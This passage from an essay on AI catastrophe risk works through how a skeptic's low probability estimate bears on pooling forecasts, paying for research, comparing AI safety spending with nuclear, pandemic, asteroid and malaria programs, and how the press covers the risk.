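| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

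With these numbers, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. The concerned group's 25% would also rest on very little, because it comes from comparing 0.05% with 0.15% and ignoring the other 99.8%.

Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn doubts that their Beliefs were equal. The concerned participants cited as evidence for catastrophe that more intelligent species had displaced less intelligent ones, while the skeptics cited the slowness of most large changes. The example shows only that two probabilities can leave it unclear where people disagree.

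Combining experts' estimates is also difficult because the result depends on how they treat the remaining probability and on the formula used. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another, with independent evidence, is 20% certain. If they have no idea about the rest, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain, respectively, that there won't be a catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard formulas the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of formula matters and that some formulas can give paradoxical results.

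A funder also can't work out how much to spend from Belief and Plausibility. Even the skeptics in the table have a Belief of 0.05% and a Plausibility of 50.05%, so a budget proportional to Plausibility would be about a thousand times larger than one proportional to Belief. Experts have less practice with these measures than with probabilities, and Lohn warns that they are still attempts to quantify something unknowable. But asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe takes little effort, and would help distinguish skeptics who have found good reasons to expect safety from those who haven't seen much evidence of danger.

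### Pooling the two groups

An official who can't tell which group is right might combine their answers. At the end of the collaboration, the skeptics' median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The simple average is about 10%.

Another common method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The skeptics' odds are 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988, or about 0.0012, and the concerned group's are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean is the square root of the two multiplied together:

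√(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0173

This converts back to a probability of about 1.7%. If the official sets the budget in proportion to the probability, they would spend almost six times as much using one average as using the other.

The simple average barely changes when the lower number does. If the skeptics had said 0.0012% instead of 0.12%, the average would still be 10%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 0.17%. But the geometric mean can be too sensitive to low answers. A single answer of zero would make it zero, and six superforecasters gave that answer in the 2022 tournament.

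*'Dissolving' AI Risk* found an even larger effect of this kind in a survey of 42 people who follow the subject. Multiplying their average answers for each step toward catastrophe gave 18.7%, while an analysis that kept the full spread of answers at each step gave a best estimate of 1.6%. As the essay explains, a catastrophe requires every step, so one very unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, and low-risk worlds are therefore more common than people expect. But if the uncertainties at each step are independent, the average risk across all worlds is still about 18.7%. The 1.6% is closer to the risk in a typical world, and a few very dangerous worlds account for much of the expected loss.

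For someone who thinks each group has an even chance of being right, the simple average is correct, because the risk is then equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%. The geometric mean makes more sense as a compromise between people who have weighed the same evidence differently. Skeptics don't think the other side is equally likely to be right, but giving its estimate even a little weight raises their overall estimate a lot. A skeptic who gives the concerned group's estimate 5% of the weight, and her own 0.12% the rest, ends up at 1.1%. To stay at 0.12% overall, she has to give the other group less than 0.6% of the weight. That is a lot of confidence to have after eight weeks of arguing with well-informed opponents, though it may be justified if she thinks they all share one mistake.

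### Paying to find out

A skeptic who distrusts her own number can also fund work to improve it. In an illustration from the adversarial collaboration, a skeptic starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe and then learns the answer to one relevant yes-or-no question. A yes raises her probability to 3.37%, and a no lowers it to 0.41%. To be consistent, she must give a yes a probability of about 20%, because 0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% is about 1%.

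Knowing the answer is useful only if it could change what she does. Suppose, as before, that a program would remove one thousandth of the risk and that American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. At her current probability of 1%, the program is worth $34 billion, so if it costs $50 billion, she should not fund it now. If the answer is yes, her probability rises to 3.37% and the program is worth about $115 billion. If the answer is no, her probability falls to 0.41% and the program is worth about $14 billion. There is a 20% chance of a yes, which would make the program worth about $65 billion more than it costs, so finding out is worth up to 20% of $65 billion, or $13 billion.

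| Cost of the program | At 1%, before learning | If yes (3.37%) | If no (0.41%) | Most worth paying for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Fund | Fund | Fund | Nothing |
| $20 billion | Fund | Fund | Don't fund | $5 billion |
| $50 billion | Don't fund | Fund | Don't fund | $13 billion |
| $120 billion | Don't fund | Don't fund | Don't fund | Nothing |

Whatever the research finds, she should fund the program at $10 billion and refuse it at $120 billion, so the research would be a waste of money at either price. At $20 billion, the research is valuable because it might lead her to cancel a program she would otherwise have funded.

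One reason to treat unreliable numbers differently from low ones is that research could change them. A skeptic who could easily move from 1% to 3.37% may have good reason to fund that research, even if a skeptic who is sure of her 1% does not. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* recommends that funders spend far more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, for example by studying how hard it is to make advanced AI do what people intend.

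The $13 billion is an upper limit, because it assumes that the research gives a clear answer in time to act on it. Most real tests would move a skeptic less than a clear answer would. Even one of the best questions in the collaboration would have narrowed the gap between the two sides by only about a percentage point. Delay would also lower the limit. If waiting for the answer made the $50 billion program half as effective, the program would be worth only $7 billion more than its cost even if the answer was yes, and the most she should pay for the research would drop to about $1.5 billion.

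## Whether the attention would do more good elsewhere

A skeptic can trust her own probability of catastrophe, believe that safety research works, and still think the money should go to malaria or nuclear security. This is an objection to premise 4, which holds that no rival use of the same resources does more good. To answer it, she has to compare how much good the next dollar would do if spent on AI risk or on something else.

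### The equal-return rule

The best way to divide a fixed budget is to move money from uses where the last dollar does less good to uses where it does more, until the last dollar does the same amount of good everywhere. If *G*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the good that comes from spending *x*<sub>i</sub> on cause *i*, the division is right when

*G*<sub>1</sub>′(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *G*<sub>2</sub>′(*x*<sub>2</sub>) = … = *λ*

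for every cause that receives anything. A cause whose first dollar does less good than *λ* gets nothing.

Suppose AI threatens 50 million lives in expectation and a neglected disease threatens 1 million. If the next $1 million would save 20 lives through AI safety and 250 through treating the disease, it should go to the disease, even though the expected loss from AI is 50 times as large. As doctors move on to patients who are harder to reach, each $1 million spent on the disease will save fewer lives, and at some point AI safety will become the better use of the money. The size of the expected loss matters only because cutting a larger loss by 1% saves more lives.

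The usual government test, whether a project saves a life for less than about $10 million, is easier to pass. A skeptic might put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.12% and accept the more optimistic assumption in the earlier table of budgets, that doubling AI safety spending would remove 0.7% of the risk. On those figures, the next $1 billion would save about 136 American lives in expectation, or one for every $7.4 million. That passes the test, but so do plenty of vaccines, road improvements and flood defenses, many of them by a wider margin.

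Legislatures cap budgets, so projects that pass a cost-benefit test still compete for funding. A skeptic who has shown that AI safety is worth more than it costs must also show that it ranks high among the projects that pass.

### What skeptics expect from other catastrophes

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also estimated the risk from other dangers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists their medians side by side. The last two columns of the table below convert these medians into expected deaths among 8 billion people, first assuming that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of humanity, the minimum under the tournament's definition, and then that it kills 25%.

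| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Expected deaths (10%) | Expected deaths (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 37 million | 84 million |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 44 million | 65 million |
| Natural and engineered pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 15 million | 37 million |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | | |

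The forecasters rated AI as one of several comparable causes of catastrophe, with nuclear war nearly twice as likely to cause one, but they rated AI as by far the most likely cause of extinction on the list. They evidently thought humanity would survive most nuclear wars and pandemics. Their medians imply that about one AI catastrophe in six would end in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54 and one biological catastrophe in 150.

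So the ranking depends on how many people the lesser disasters kill. AI comes first if they kill 10% of humanity, and nuclear war comes first if they kill more than about 14%.

The forecasters' median extinction risks for the four causes sum to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. The tournament asked about the total separately, and medians need not add up. AI accounts for 38% of the stated total but about 80% of the sum of the four causes. The pathogen figures are weaker than the others because they come from a one-time survey after the tournament. The funders had worried that discussing engineered diseases during the tournament might spread dangerous ideas.

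The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI one by 2030 (0.5% against 0.01%), but only 2.5 times as likely by 2050. In 2022, an official who cared mostly about the next few years would have had good reason to work on nuclear weapons first, although superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress in AI.

In the more recent panel of AI experts, the ranking depends heavily on that progress. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's estimate of AI risk this century by their estimate of total catastrophic risk. The median share was about 30% if AI progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. A skeptic who expects slow progress should therefore see AI as less than half of the total risk, much as the superforecasters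 did in 2022.

Some experts gave AI a high share of the risk because they expect it to play a part in almost every route to disaster. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, the deaths count as both an AI catastrophe and a biological one. On this view, part of the spending on vaccines and disease surveillance counts as protection against AI. Other experts saw the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right.

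### How the forecasters would divide the money

The tournament's organizers also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 extra researchers among efforts to prevent catastrophes. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share every time, even though the superforecasters were skeptics whose median probability of extinction from AI was below half a percent.

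Superforecasters answered differently when asked to imagine that nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophes and that they had $50 billion to distribute. In the survey after the tournament, they gave the most to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less than nuclear risk in total but was further from having enough, which would be an application of the equal-return rule.

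This is good evidence about 2022 but poor evidence about 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites a figure of about $50 million for world spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. The world will spend around $3 billion this year. Even if the two totals cover slightly different things, the cheap opportunities that made more spending attractive in 2022 may have gone. The forecasters also chose only among catastrophic risks, so their answers don't show whether they would have preferred to buy bed nets.

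### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

The world now spends more on AI safety than the US National Nuclear Security Administration spends on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress gave the agency $2.37 billion for nonproliferation in fiscal year 2026 and $20.4 billion for weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. Nonproliferation funding has hardly changed. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $2.40 billion for 2025 and a request for $2.39 billion for 2027.

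The comparison is rough because nonproliferation is only one way to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, and it does little to prevent a war between countries that already have large arsenals. Supporters of the weapons budget would say that it deters such a war, while opponents would say that it makes one more dangerous.

Private donors may be able to find cheaper work. In January 2026 a group of foundations awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects to reduce nuclear dangers, chosen from nearly 500 applications (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). One grant of $440,000 was for crisis channels and routes to arms control between nuclear rivals. The fund turned away 97% of its applicants, so it could probably use more money, though some of the rejected ideas will have been bad. As with AI safety, nobody can measure how much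 any of these projects lowers the probability of a war.

Pandemics are easier to study because they keep happening. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, estimate that it would be worth giving up more than 10% of consumption every year to be rid of major pandemics. They note that a virus as deadly as the 1918 influenza could kill more than 10 million people in the United States today. They could only guess at the cost of prevention. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), they had assumed that a permanent 2% tax on consumption would pay for eliminating the risk of a "mega-virus" that strikes about once in 50 years.

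For Americans, 2% of consumption is about $380 billion a year, more than 20 times what Shulman and Thornley would spend on pandemic preparedness. Even at that price, the benefit would be several times the cost. Preparedness also has an advantage for anyone who distrusts forecasts, because better surveillance and faster vaccines help in ordinary outbreaks even if the catastrophe never comes. Much AI safety research has no such everyday use, although work that makes current systems more reliable does.

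### Asteroid defense

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about 43 times as likely as one from all non-human causes combined, including asteroids. Yet the United States spends around $300 million a year defending Earth from asteroids, and hardly anyone calls this alarmist.

NASA used to spend much less on planetary defense. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across by 2020. For the next five years, NASA spent less than $4 million annually on the search, less than the travel budget for its headquarters staff, according to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*. Spending reached $150 million about a decade later. Staffing grew more slowly. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that one full-time employee was overseeing the observation program in 2014.

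NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requests $304.2 million for planetary defense, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that will look for asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For fiscal year 2027, a committee bill provides $283.7 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). The telescope will cost $1.2 billion in all and should launch by June 2028, according to The Space Review.

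Taxpayers can see the results of this spending. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known asteroids wider than a kilometer, with about 50 still to find, so that search is about 95% complete. Astronomers have found 11,373 asteroids wider than 140 meters and expect another 14,000, so they have found less than half. Each discovery lets them calculate whether one more object is on course for Earth.

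NASA planned for the budget to rise to $346 million in 2027 and then fall to about $80 million once it had paid for the telescope. This follows the equal-return rule fairly well, because astronomers have a specific job to do and funding falls when the most expensive part is finished, whatever the remaining probability of an impact.

Scaling up the asteroid budget in proportion to the risk makes sense only if a dollar removes the same share of both risks. In that case, if AI is 43 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the same standard seems to support spending about $13 billion a year on it. But astronomers know which asteroids they haven't found and how to look for them, while AI safety researchers have no catalog to complete. The asteroid program does show that a government can take a very unlikely catastrophe seriously, at modest cost, without telling anyone to be afraid.

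### The cost of saving a life

Global health is AI safety's strongest competitor, because some health programs are cheap and researchers have measured their effects. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000.

The table below gives comparable figures for AI safety. They are estimates of what the next $1 billion would achieve, assuming the world already spends $30 billion over ten years. The two right-hand columns use the same assumptions about research as the earlier table of budgets.

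| Probability and people counted | Lives at stake in expectation | Cost per life if doubling the budget removes 0.7% of the risk | Cost per life if it removes 0.07% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe, present population | 9.6 million | $310,000 | $3.1 million |
| 1% chance that more than 60% die, present population | 48 million | $63,000 | $630,000 |
| 32% chance that more than 60% die, present population | 1.5 billion | $2,000 | $20,000 |
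| 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe, future people included, 3% extinction risk per century from all causes | 400 million | $7,500 | $75,000 |
| Same, with AI as the only extinction risk | 10 billion | $300 | $3,000 |

All these costs are well below the $10 million that American agencies will pay to save a life, but most are well above the cost of saving one with bed nets. A skeptic who counts only the present population and puts the chance of losing most of humanity at 1% should expect bed nets to save about 16 times as many lives per dollar as safety research, even if the research works fairly well. If it works poorly, bed nets save about 160 times as many.

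This choice therefore depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. On the more favorable assumption about research, AI safety does as much good as bed nets if that probability is about 16%. Leaving future generations aside, the collaboration's concerned group, which puts it at 32%, should prefer AI safety, while its skeptics should prefer bed nets.

A skeptic can still prefer AI safety if future people count and humanity is otherwise fairly safe, as the last row shows. That case relies on the assumption about distant centuries that Thorstad attacks. She can also prefer it if she has found an unusually good project. To match bed nets at a 1% probability, a $1 million grant has to remove about one part in 190,000 of the risk. Some early grants may have done so, but a funder would need a specific reason to expect the next one to.

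Asteroid defense also costs more per life saved than bed nets. Chevalier's estimate of $0.75 million per American life becomes roughly $31,000 per life if the collisions would kill people everywhere. So a country that pays for asteroid defense can't consistently reject AI safety just because malaria programs are cheaper, since the same standard would rule out its asteroid telescopes.

The comparison with bed nets matters most to foundations and individual donors, because they can give to almost anything, while most agencies and companies have fewer options.

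### Catastrophes that depend on one another

The calculations so far have treated each danger separately. Martin and Pindyck proved in 2015 that this can give the wrong answer. In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless averted. Each would halve consumption at that date, so together they would leave a quarter of it. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption today and 35% at the future date.

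Society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert either of two catastrophes if the other were going to happen anyway, so each project looks worthwhile at a cost of 35%. But paying for one leaves people with only 65% of what they had, and a further sacrifice hurts more when they are poorer. They would then give up at most 33% of what remains to avert the second, which still costs 35%, so the best policy is to avert exactly one catastrophe and accept the other. Averting both is still better than averting neither, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis can fail to show that averting both is a mistake.

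Tackling the worst danger first can also be a mistake. In another example, averting the largest of three catastrophes is worth half of consumption and costs a third, while averting each of the other two is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. Society should avert the two smaller ones and leave the largest alone, even though the largest would be the best choice if it could avert only one. Averting all three would be better than averting only the largest, but worse than averting only the two smaller ones.

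Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven real dangers, not including AI, using numbers they describe as speculative. The values of averting each danger separately add up to 46% of consumption, but averting all seven together is worth only 34%. If society moderately dislikes risk, it should avert all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. If it dislikes risk more strongly, it should avert the climate catastrophe but leave out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

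The effect is large only when the projects are large compared with the whole economy. A skeptic's number supports a budget of roughly $2 billion to $20 billion a year, which is less than 0.1% of American GDP. Spending that much would not make anyone noticeably poorer, so a skeptic can judge AI safety by the ordinary test. The effect matters much more for Jones's published figure of 15.8% of GDP, which leaves out any spending the country might also want on pandemics and nuclear war. It could also matter for small projects if there were enough of them, because their costs add up.

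When a planner can choose how far to reduce each risk, the equal-return rule applies again, with one change. As long as the first steps against every danger are cheap and the last ones prohibitively expensive, the extra benefit per unit of extra cost should be the same for all of them. But the return that every project must reach rises as society averts more of the total danger.

Other dangers can also make a project more valuable. In Martin and Pindyck's model, a pandemic is worse if a war may already have made people poor. But other threats to humanity's survival make preventing extinction from AI less valuable in Thorstad's model.

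### Dividing money among worldviews

The cost of saving a life through AI safety ranges from $300 to more than $3 million, depending partly on whether future people count and how long humanity will last. A donor who can't settle those questions might average the answers. Suppose she gives 8% credence to the view behind the $300 figure and 92% to the view that only the present population counts, which puts the cost at $310,000 a life. On average, $1 million spent on AI safety would then save about 270 lives, compared with 250 if spent on bed nets. She would therefore give all her next dollars to AI safety because of a view she considers very unlikely, since the number of lives saved would be so much higher if that view were right.

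Many donors are uncomfortable with this and instead split their budget among a few worldviews, meaning sets of moral and factual assumptions. They spend each share on whatever looks best by that worldview's standards. Coefficient Giving calls this "worldview diversification." A donor with the credences above might give 8% to AI safety and 92% to global health.

One reason to split the money is diminishing returns, which already lead the equal-return rule to spread it. Splitting also protects against a mistake that affects many grants at once. If the $300 figure comes from a wrong assumption about distant centuries, a donor who relied on it alone would have wasted all their money. Fairness is another reason to split. People with different worldviews who had to share one budget, and didn't yet know which of them would find the best opportunities, would probably agree to guarantee each other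 a share.

One obvious weakness of the method is that the shares depend on how one draws the boundaries between worldviews. Someone who treats malaria, farm animals and criminal justice as three worldviews and AI as one will give AI less than someone who groups the first three together. Fixed shares can also keep money in an area after its good projects have run out. And a donor who trusts her average estimates of 270 lives against 250 does less good, by those estimates, when she splits her money. I expect few skeptics to trust their averages that far, because most of the 270 comes from a view they think has an 8% chance of being right.

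### Harms that go untreated

Critics of AI safety spending can point to people who are sick now. Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health, is allocating $1 billion this year to catastrophic risks. At $4,000 a life, the same money would prevent 250,000 deaths that are otherwise nearly certain, and researchers could check afterward whether it had. If an AI catastrophe was never going to happen, the AI share of the money bought nothing, and no one will ever be able to prove whether it helped. Talented people are also scarce, and a researcher who spends ten years on a hypothetical takeover is not working on fraud, faulty medical software or other harms that AI already causes.

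The usual reply is that very little is spent on AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the spending at close to zero percent of world GDP and cites an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications are about safety. In 2022, about 400 people worldwide were working on aligning AI with human intentions. The paper concludes that underinvestment is "colossal."

The spending's small share of GDP is a weak answer to this criticism, because the same money could save many lives elsewhere. At the current cost of saving a life with bed nets, the world's $3 billion would save 750,000 lives a year. The cost would rise, since malaria kills only around 600,000 people a year and the last of them are much harder to reach than the first, but even at five times the cost the money would save 150,000. The paper's conclusion also depends on comparing current spending with what a planner would pay for certainty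 that AI will turn out well, which no one can actually buy.

The reply works better against the claim that these harms go untreated because of AI safety. The proposed increase in the American nuclear weapons budget for 2027, about $7 billion, is more than twice what the world spends on AI safety. If AI safety funding stopped tomorrow, most of the money from AI companies and government technology agencies would probably go to other technical work, and very little to malaria. The critics' argument is strongest for donors who would otherwise have funded global health. A skeptic who gives to both, counts only people alive today and puts the risk at 1% should move money toward bed nets until saving a life with them costs as much as it does through the best AI safety project she can find.

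## What it implies for press coverage

A journalist who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely has to decide whether to cover the risk, how much space to give it, and how to word the probability. Expected loss helps mainly with the first decision. The collaboration's skeptics gave a probability of 0.12%, which works out to an expected loss of about 5,500 American lives a year, and newspapers regularly cover dangers that kill far fewer people.

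An editor can't work out from a skeptic's probability of AI catastrophe alone how much space to give the subject. If she divided her pages in proportion to expected deaths, AI catastrophe would get about 15% as much room as road accidents, and heart disease would get far more than either. No newspaper works this way, and for good reason. Readers benefit from learning something new or something they can act on, and the tenth article about an unchanged probability usually offers neither.

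Coverage can also frighten people and give authority to whoever the reporter quotes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes how opinions changed at a Harvard event where Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI could cause extinction and a moderator raised counterarguments. Nine of the 15 attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. The average rise in that group was 12 percentage points, a hundred times the 0.12% probability that the skeptics assign. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience was small and had chosen to come, but many newspaper readers are also new to the subject. An editor who thinks the risk is 0.12% could easily publish a story that leaves those readers with a much higher estimate.

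### The coronavirus in early 2020

In January and February 2020, many news outlets told readers not to worry about the new coronavirus. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, lists examples, including a tweet in which Vox asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No."

Alexander criticizes the press for how it handled uncertainty about the pandemic, not for failing to predict it. Even superforecasters, on February 20, gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and there were. Journalists said they had only relayed what experts told them, so he asks how confident those experts were. If an expert who said "this probably won't be a disaster" meant that the chance of disaster was 10%, then the headline should have been the 10%, which was ample reason to prepare, instead of the reassurance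 readers got.

Few of the experts gave a probability, so nobody knows whether their figure was 10%. Alexander's criticism still holds, because he is asking reporters to find out what the figure is.

Alexander illustrates the mistake with a survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of its frequent users had paid to have their brains frozen after death, in case future scientists could revive them. Yet the frequent users put the chance of this working at 12%, while people with no interest in the procedure put it at 15%. He thinks the uninterested people stopped at "it probably won't work," while the frequent users asked whether a 12% chance was worth the price.

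The journalist Kelsey Piper covered the coronavirus better than most in 2020. On February 6 she wrote that it probably wouldn't become a "nightmare pandemic" but that it still might, and that it was too early to tell people they had nothing to worry about. She then urged readers in another article to buy food and other essentials, which was good advice even though her prediction turned out to be wrong. A journalist who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can write about the risk in much the same way.

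But the two cases differ in ways that matter to editors. A 10% chance is about 80 times as large as 0.12%. The virus was also only weeks away, and readers could stock up or cancel a trip, while most people can do little about AI except vote or give money. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that doomsday posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. The pandemic is a good precedent for explaining the odds clearly and asking what governments have prepared, but a weaker one for urgent daily coverage.

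### Scares that came to nothing

In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned readers about Ebola, quoting an official projection that there could be a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000, nearly all in three West African countries. Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because her point was that the outbreak might become a disaster, and warnings like hers may have helped contain it. But a reader who remembers only the projection of a million cases may well take the next warning less seriously.

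The journalist Tom Chivers describes the resulting incentives in an essay for UnHerd about his own coverage of the coronavirus. His first article, in January 2020, said that it would not be the next Black Death, which was true but committed him to almost nothing. He explains that when journalists warn of dangers that do have a 10% chance of happening, nothing happens nine times out of ten and they look stupid, so it is safer to say what everyone else is saying.

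This problem gets worse as the probability falls. If a newspaper warns of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen. If each has a 0.12% chance, that figure drops to about 1%. A newspaper could report many such dangers accurately without any of them ever happening.

The best way to keep readers from feeling misled when no catastrophe happens is to state the low odds in the warning itself. An article can say that a catastrophe will probably never happen and explain why some people are preparing for one anyway.

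### Fear of looking foolish

Scientists worry about their reputations, which affects what they will tell reporters. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) describes a "reputation trap," a subject so disreputable that anyone who approaches it with an open mind risks ridicule. His example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature. Physicists told him it was very unlikely but not impossible. Yet most scientists and science journalists avoided the subject, so new evidence got little attention. Price helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk partly to lend respectability to neglected dangers, some of which he had described to a co-founder as "a bit flakey."

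Cold fusion is an awkward example, because the scientists who ignored it seem to have lost very little. In 2015 Price was hopeful about an Italian engineer's reactor and had bet a dinner on it, but it has not become a practical source of power. His argument could still hold even if most outsiders are wrong. If one neglected warning in a hundred concerns a real catastrophe, ignoring all of them could do far more harm than investigating them.

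In *Big bang, low bar*, Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and dismissed warnings of extinction as fearmongering. He draws a comparison with an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Dismissing a possible catastrophe should therefore require much stronger evidence than investigating it. Price says *Nature* dismissed the warnings without a body of expertise comparable to that of the worried scientists.

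He is right about the dismissal, but his argument doesn't settle how much coverage the subject should get. An editor can agree that the risk deserves investigation and still think her readers need to hear more about automated hiring.

### How much coverage catastrophe gets

Before September 2026, catastrophe was a small part of AI news. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analyzed 42,853 English-language articles about AI that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 articles that reported a harm and to sort the harms into categories. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of these articles, societal risks such as job losses and political deception in 50.6%, and environmental risks in 1.86%.

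About 3% of all the AI articles mentioned an existential risk. This figure is approximate, since the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and the model often assigned different categories than human coders did.

Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* reports that AI made up roughly 10% of all stories in more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026. If 3% of those AI stories mentioned existential risk, then about one in 330 of all stories did. Climate change appeared in around one in 50.

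In the 27-country sample, right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, in 9.1% of their articles on AI harms compared with 6.8%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, found that when American outlets wrote about the safety of AI systems, those on the right tended to describe mass harm or extinction, while those on the left tended to describe unreliable products with weak safeguards.

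Other studies disagree about the general tone of AI news. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American dailies were cautious and wrote more about current effects than speculative futures. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also found that North American coverage emphasized caution over innovation. But the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites research suggesting that coverage was largely industry-led. These findings are compatible, since a newspaper can write cautiously about chatbots and still get most of its story ideas from the companies that make them. None of the studies suggests that extinction dominated the news.

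### After Coxon's resignation

That changed for at least a few weeks in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives." His post on X had more than 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

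Some critics thought the press had been fooled. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the AI industry of persuading journalists to "hyperventilate" over claims with little basis in reality, though he accepted that rushed adoption of AI could kill many people. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that talk of doom draws attention away from data centers and military AI while executives get rich. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) objected that reporters give well-known doomsayers a platform without knowing much about the movement behind the doomsayers' ideas.

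The suspicion of marketing is reasonable, because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. It fits Coxon less well, since he had just resigned and was accusing his former employers of recklessness. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether talk of extinction causes hype and investment. A simpler explanation for both is that ChatGPT's success attracted investors and, by speeding up AI development, made more people worry. A company can also profit from a true warning. Reporters should tell readers who stands to gain, whether a source is giving a warning or is offering reassurance and works for an employer that opposes regulation.

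Leaving the subject out would also mislead readers, who might assume that no informed person takes the possibility of AI catastrophe seriously. Neither the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey nor the median skeptic in the collaboration put the chance at zero. In 2023 the *Columbia Journalism Review* suggested that the disagreement among experts was enough to make AI an existential question that journalists might have to get used to covering.

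Some skeptics object mainly to unwarranted confidence. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that human-level AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and asks for a distinction between serious concerns and sweeping predictions. Journalists can keep to that distinction by giving the exact figure when they report a 0.12% estimate.

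### Whether readers lose sight of other harms

Lennard's worry that extinction stories distract from existing harms is partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about extinction, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group saw none.

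The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read them rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

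In the second experiment, however, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no drop. Their title therefore slightly overstates their results, which show no consistent distraction after one brief exposure.

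Surveys suggest that people can worry about both extinction and more immediate harms from AI. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern rises more when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

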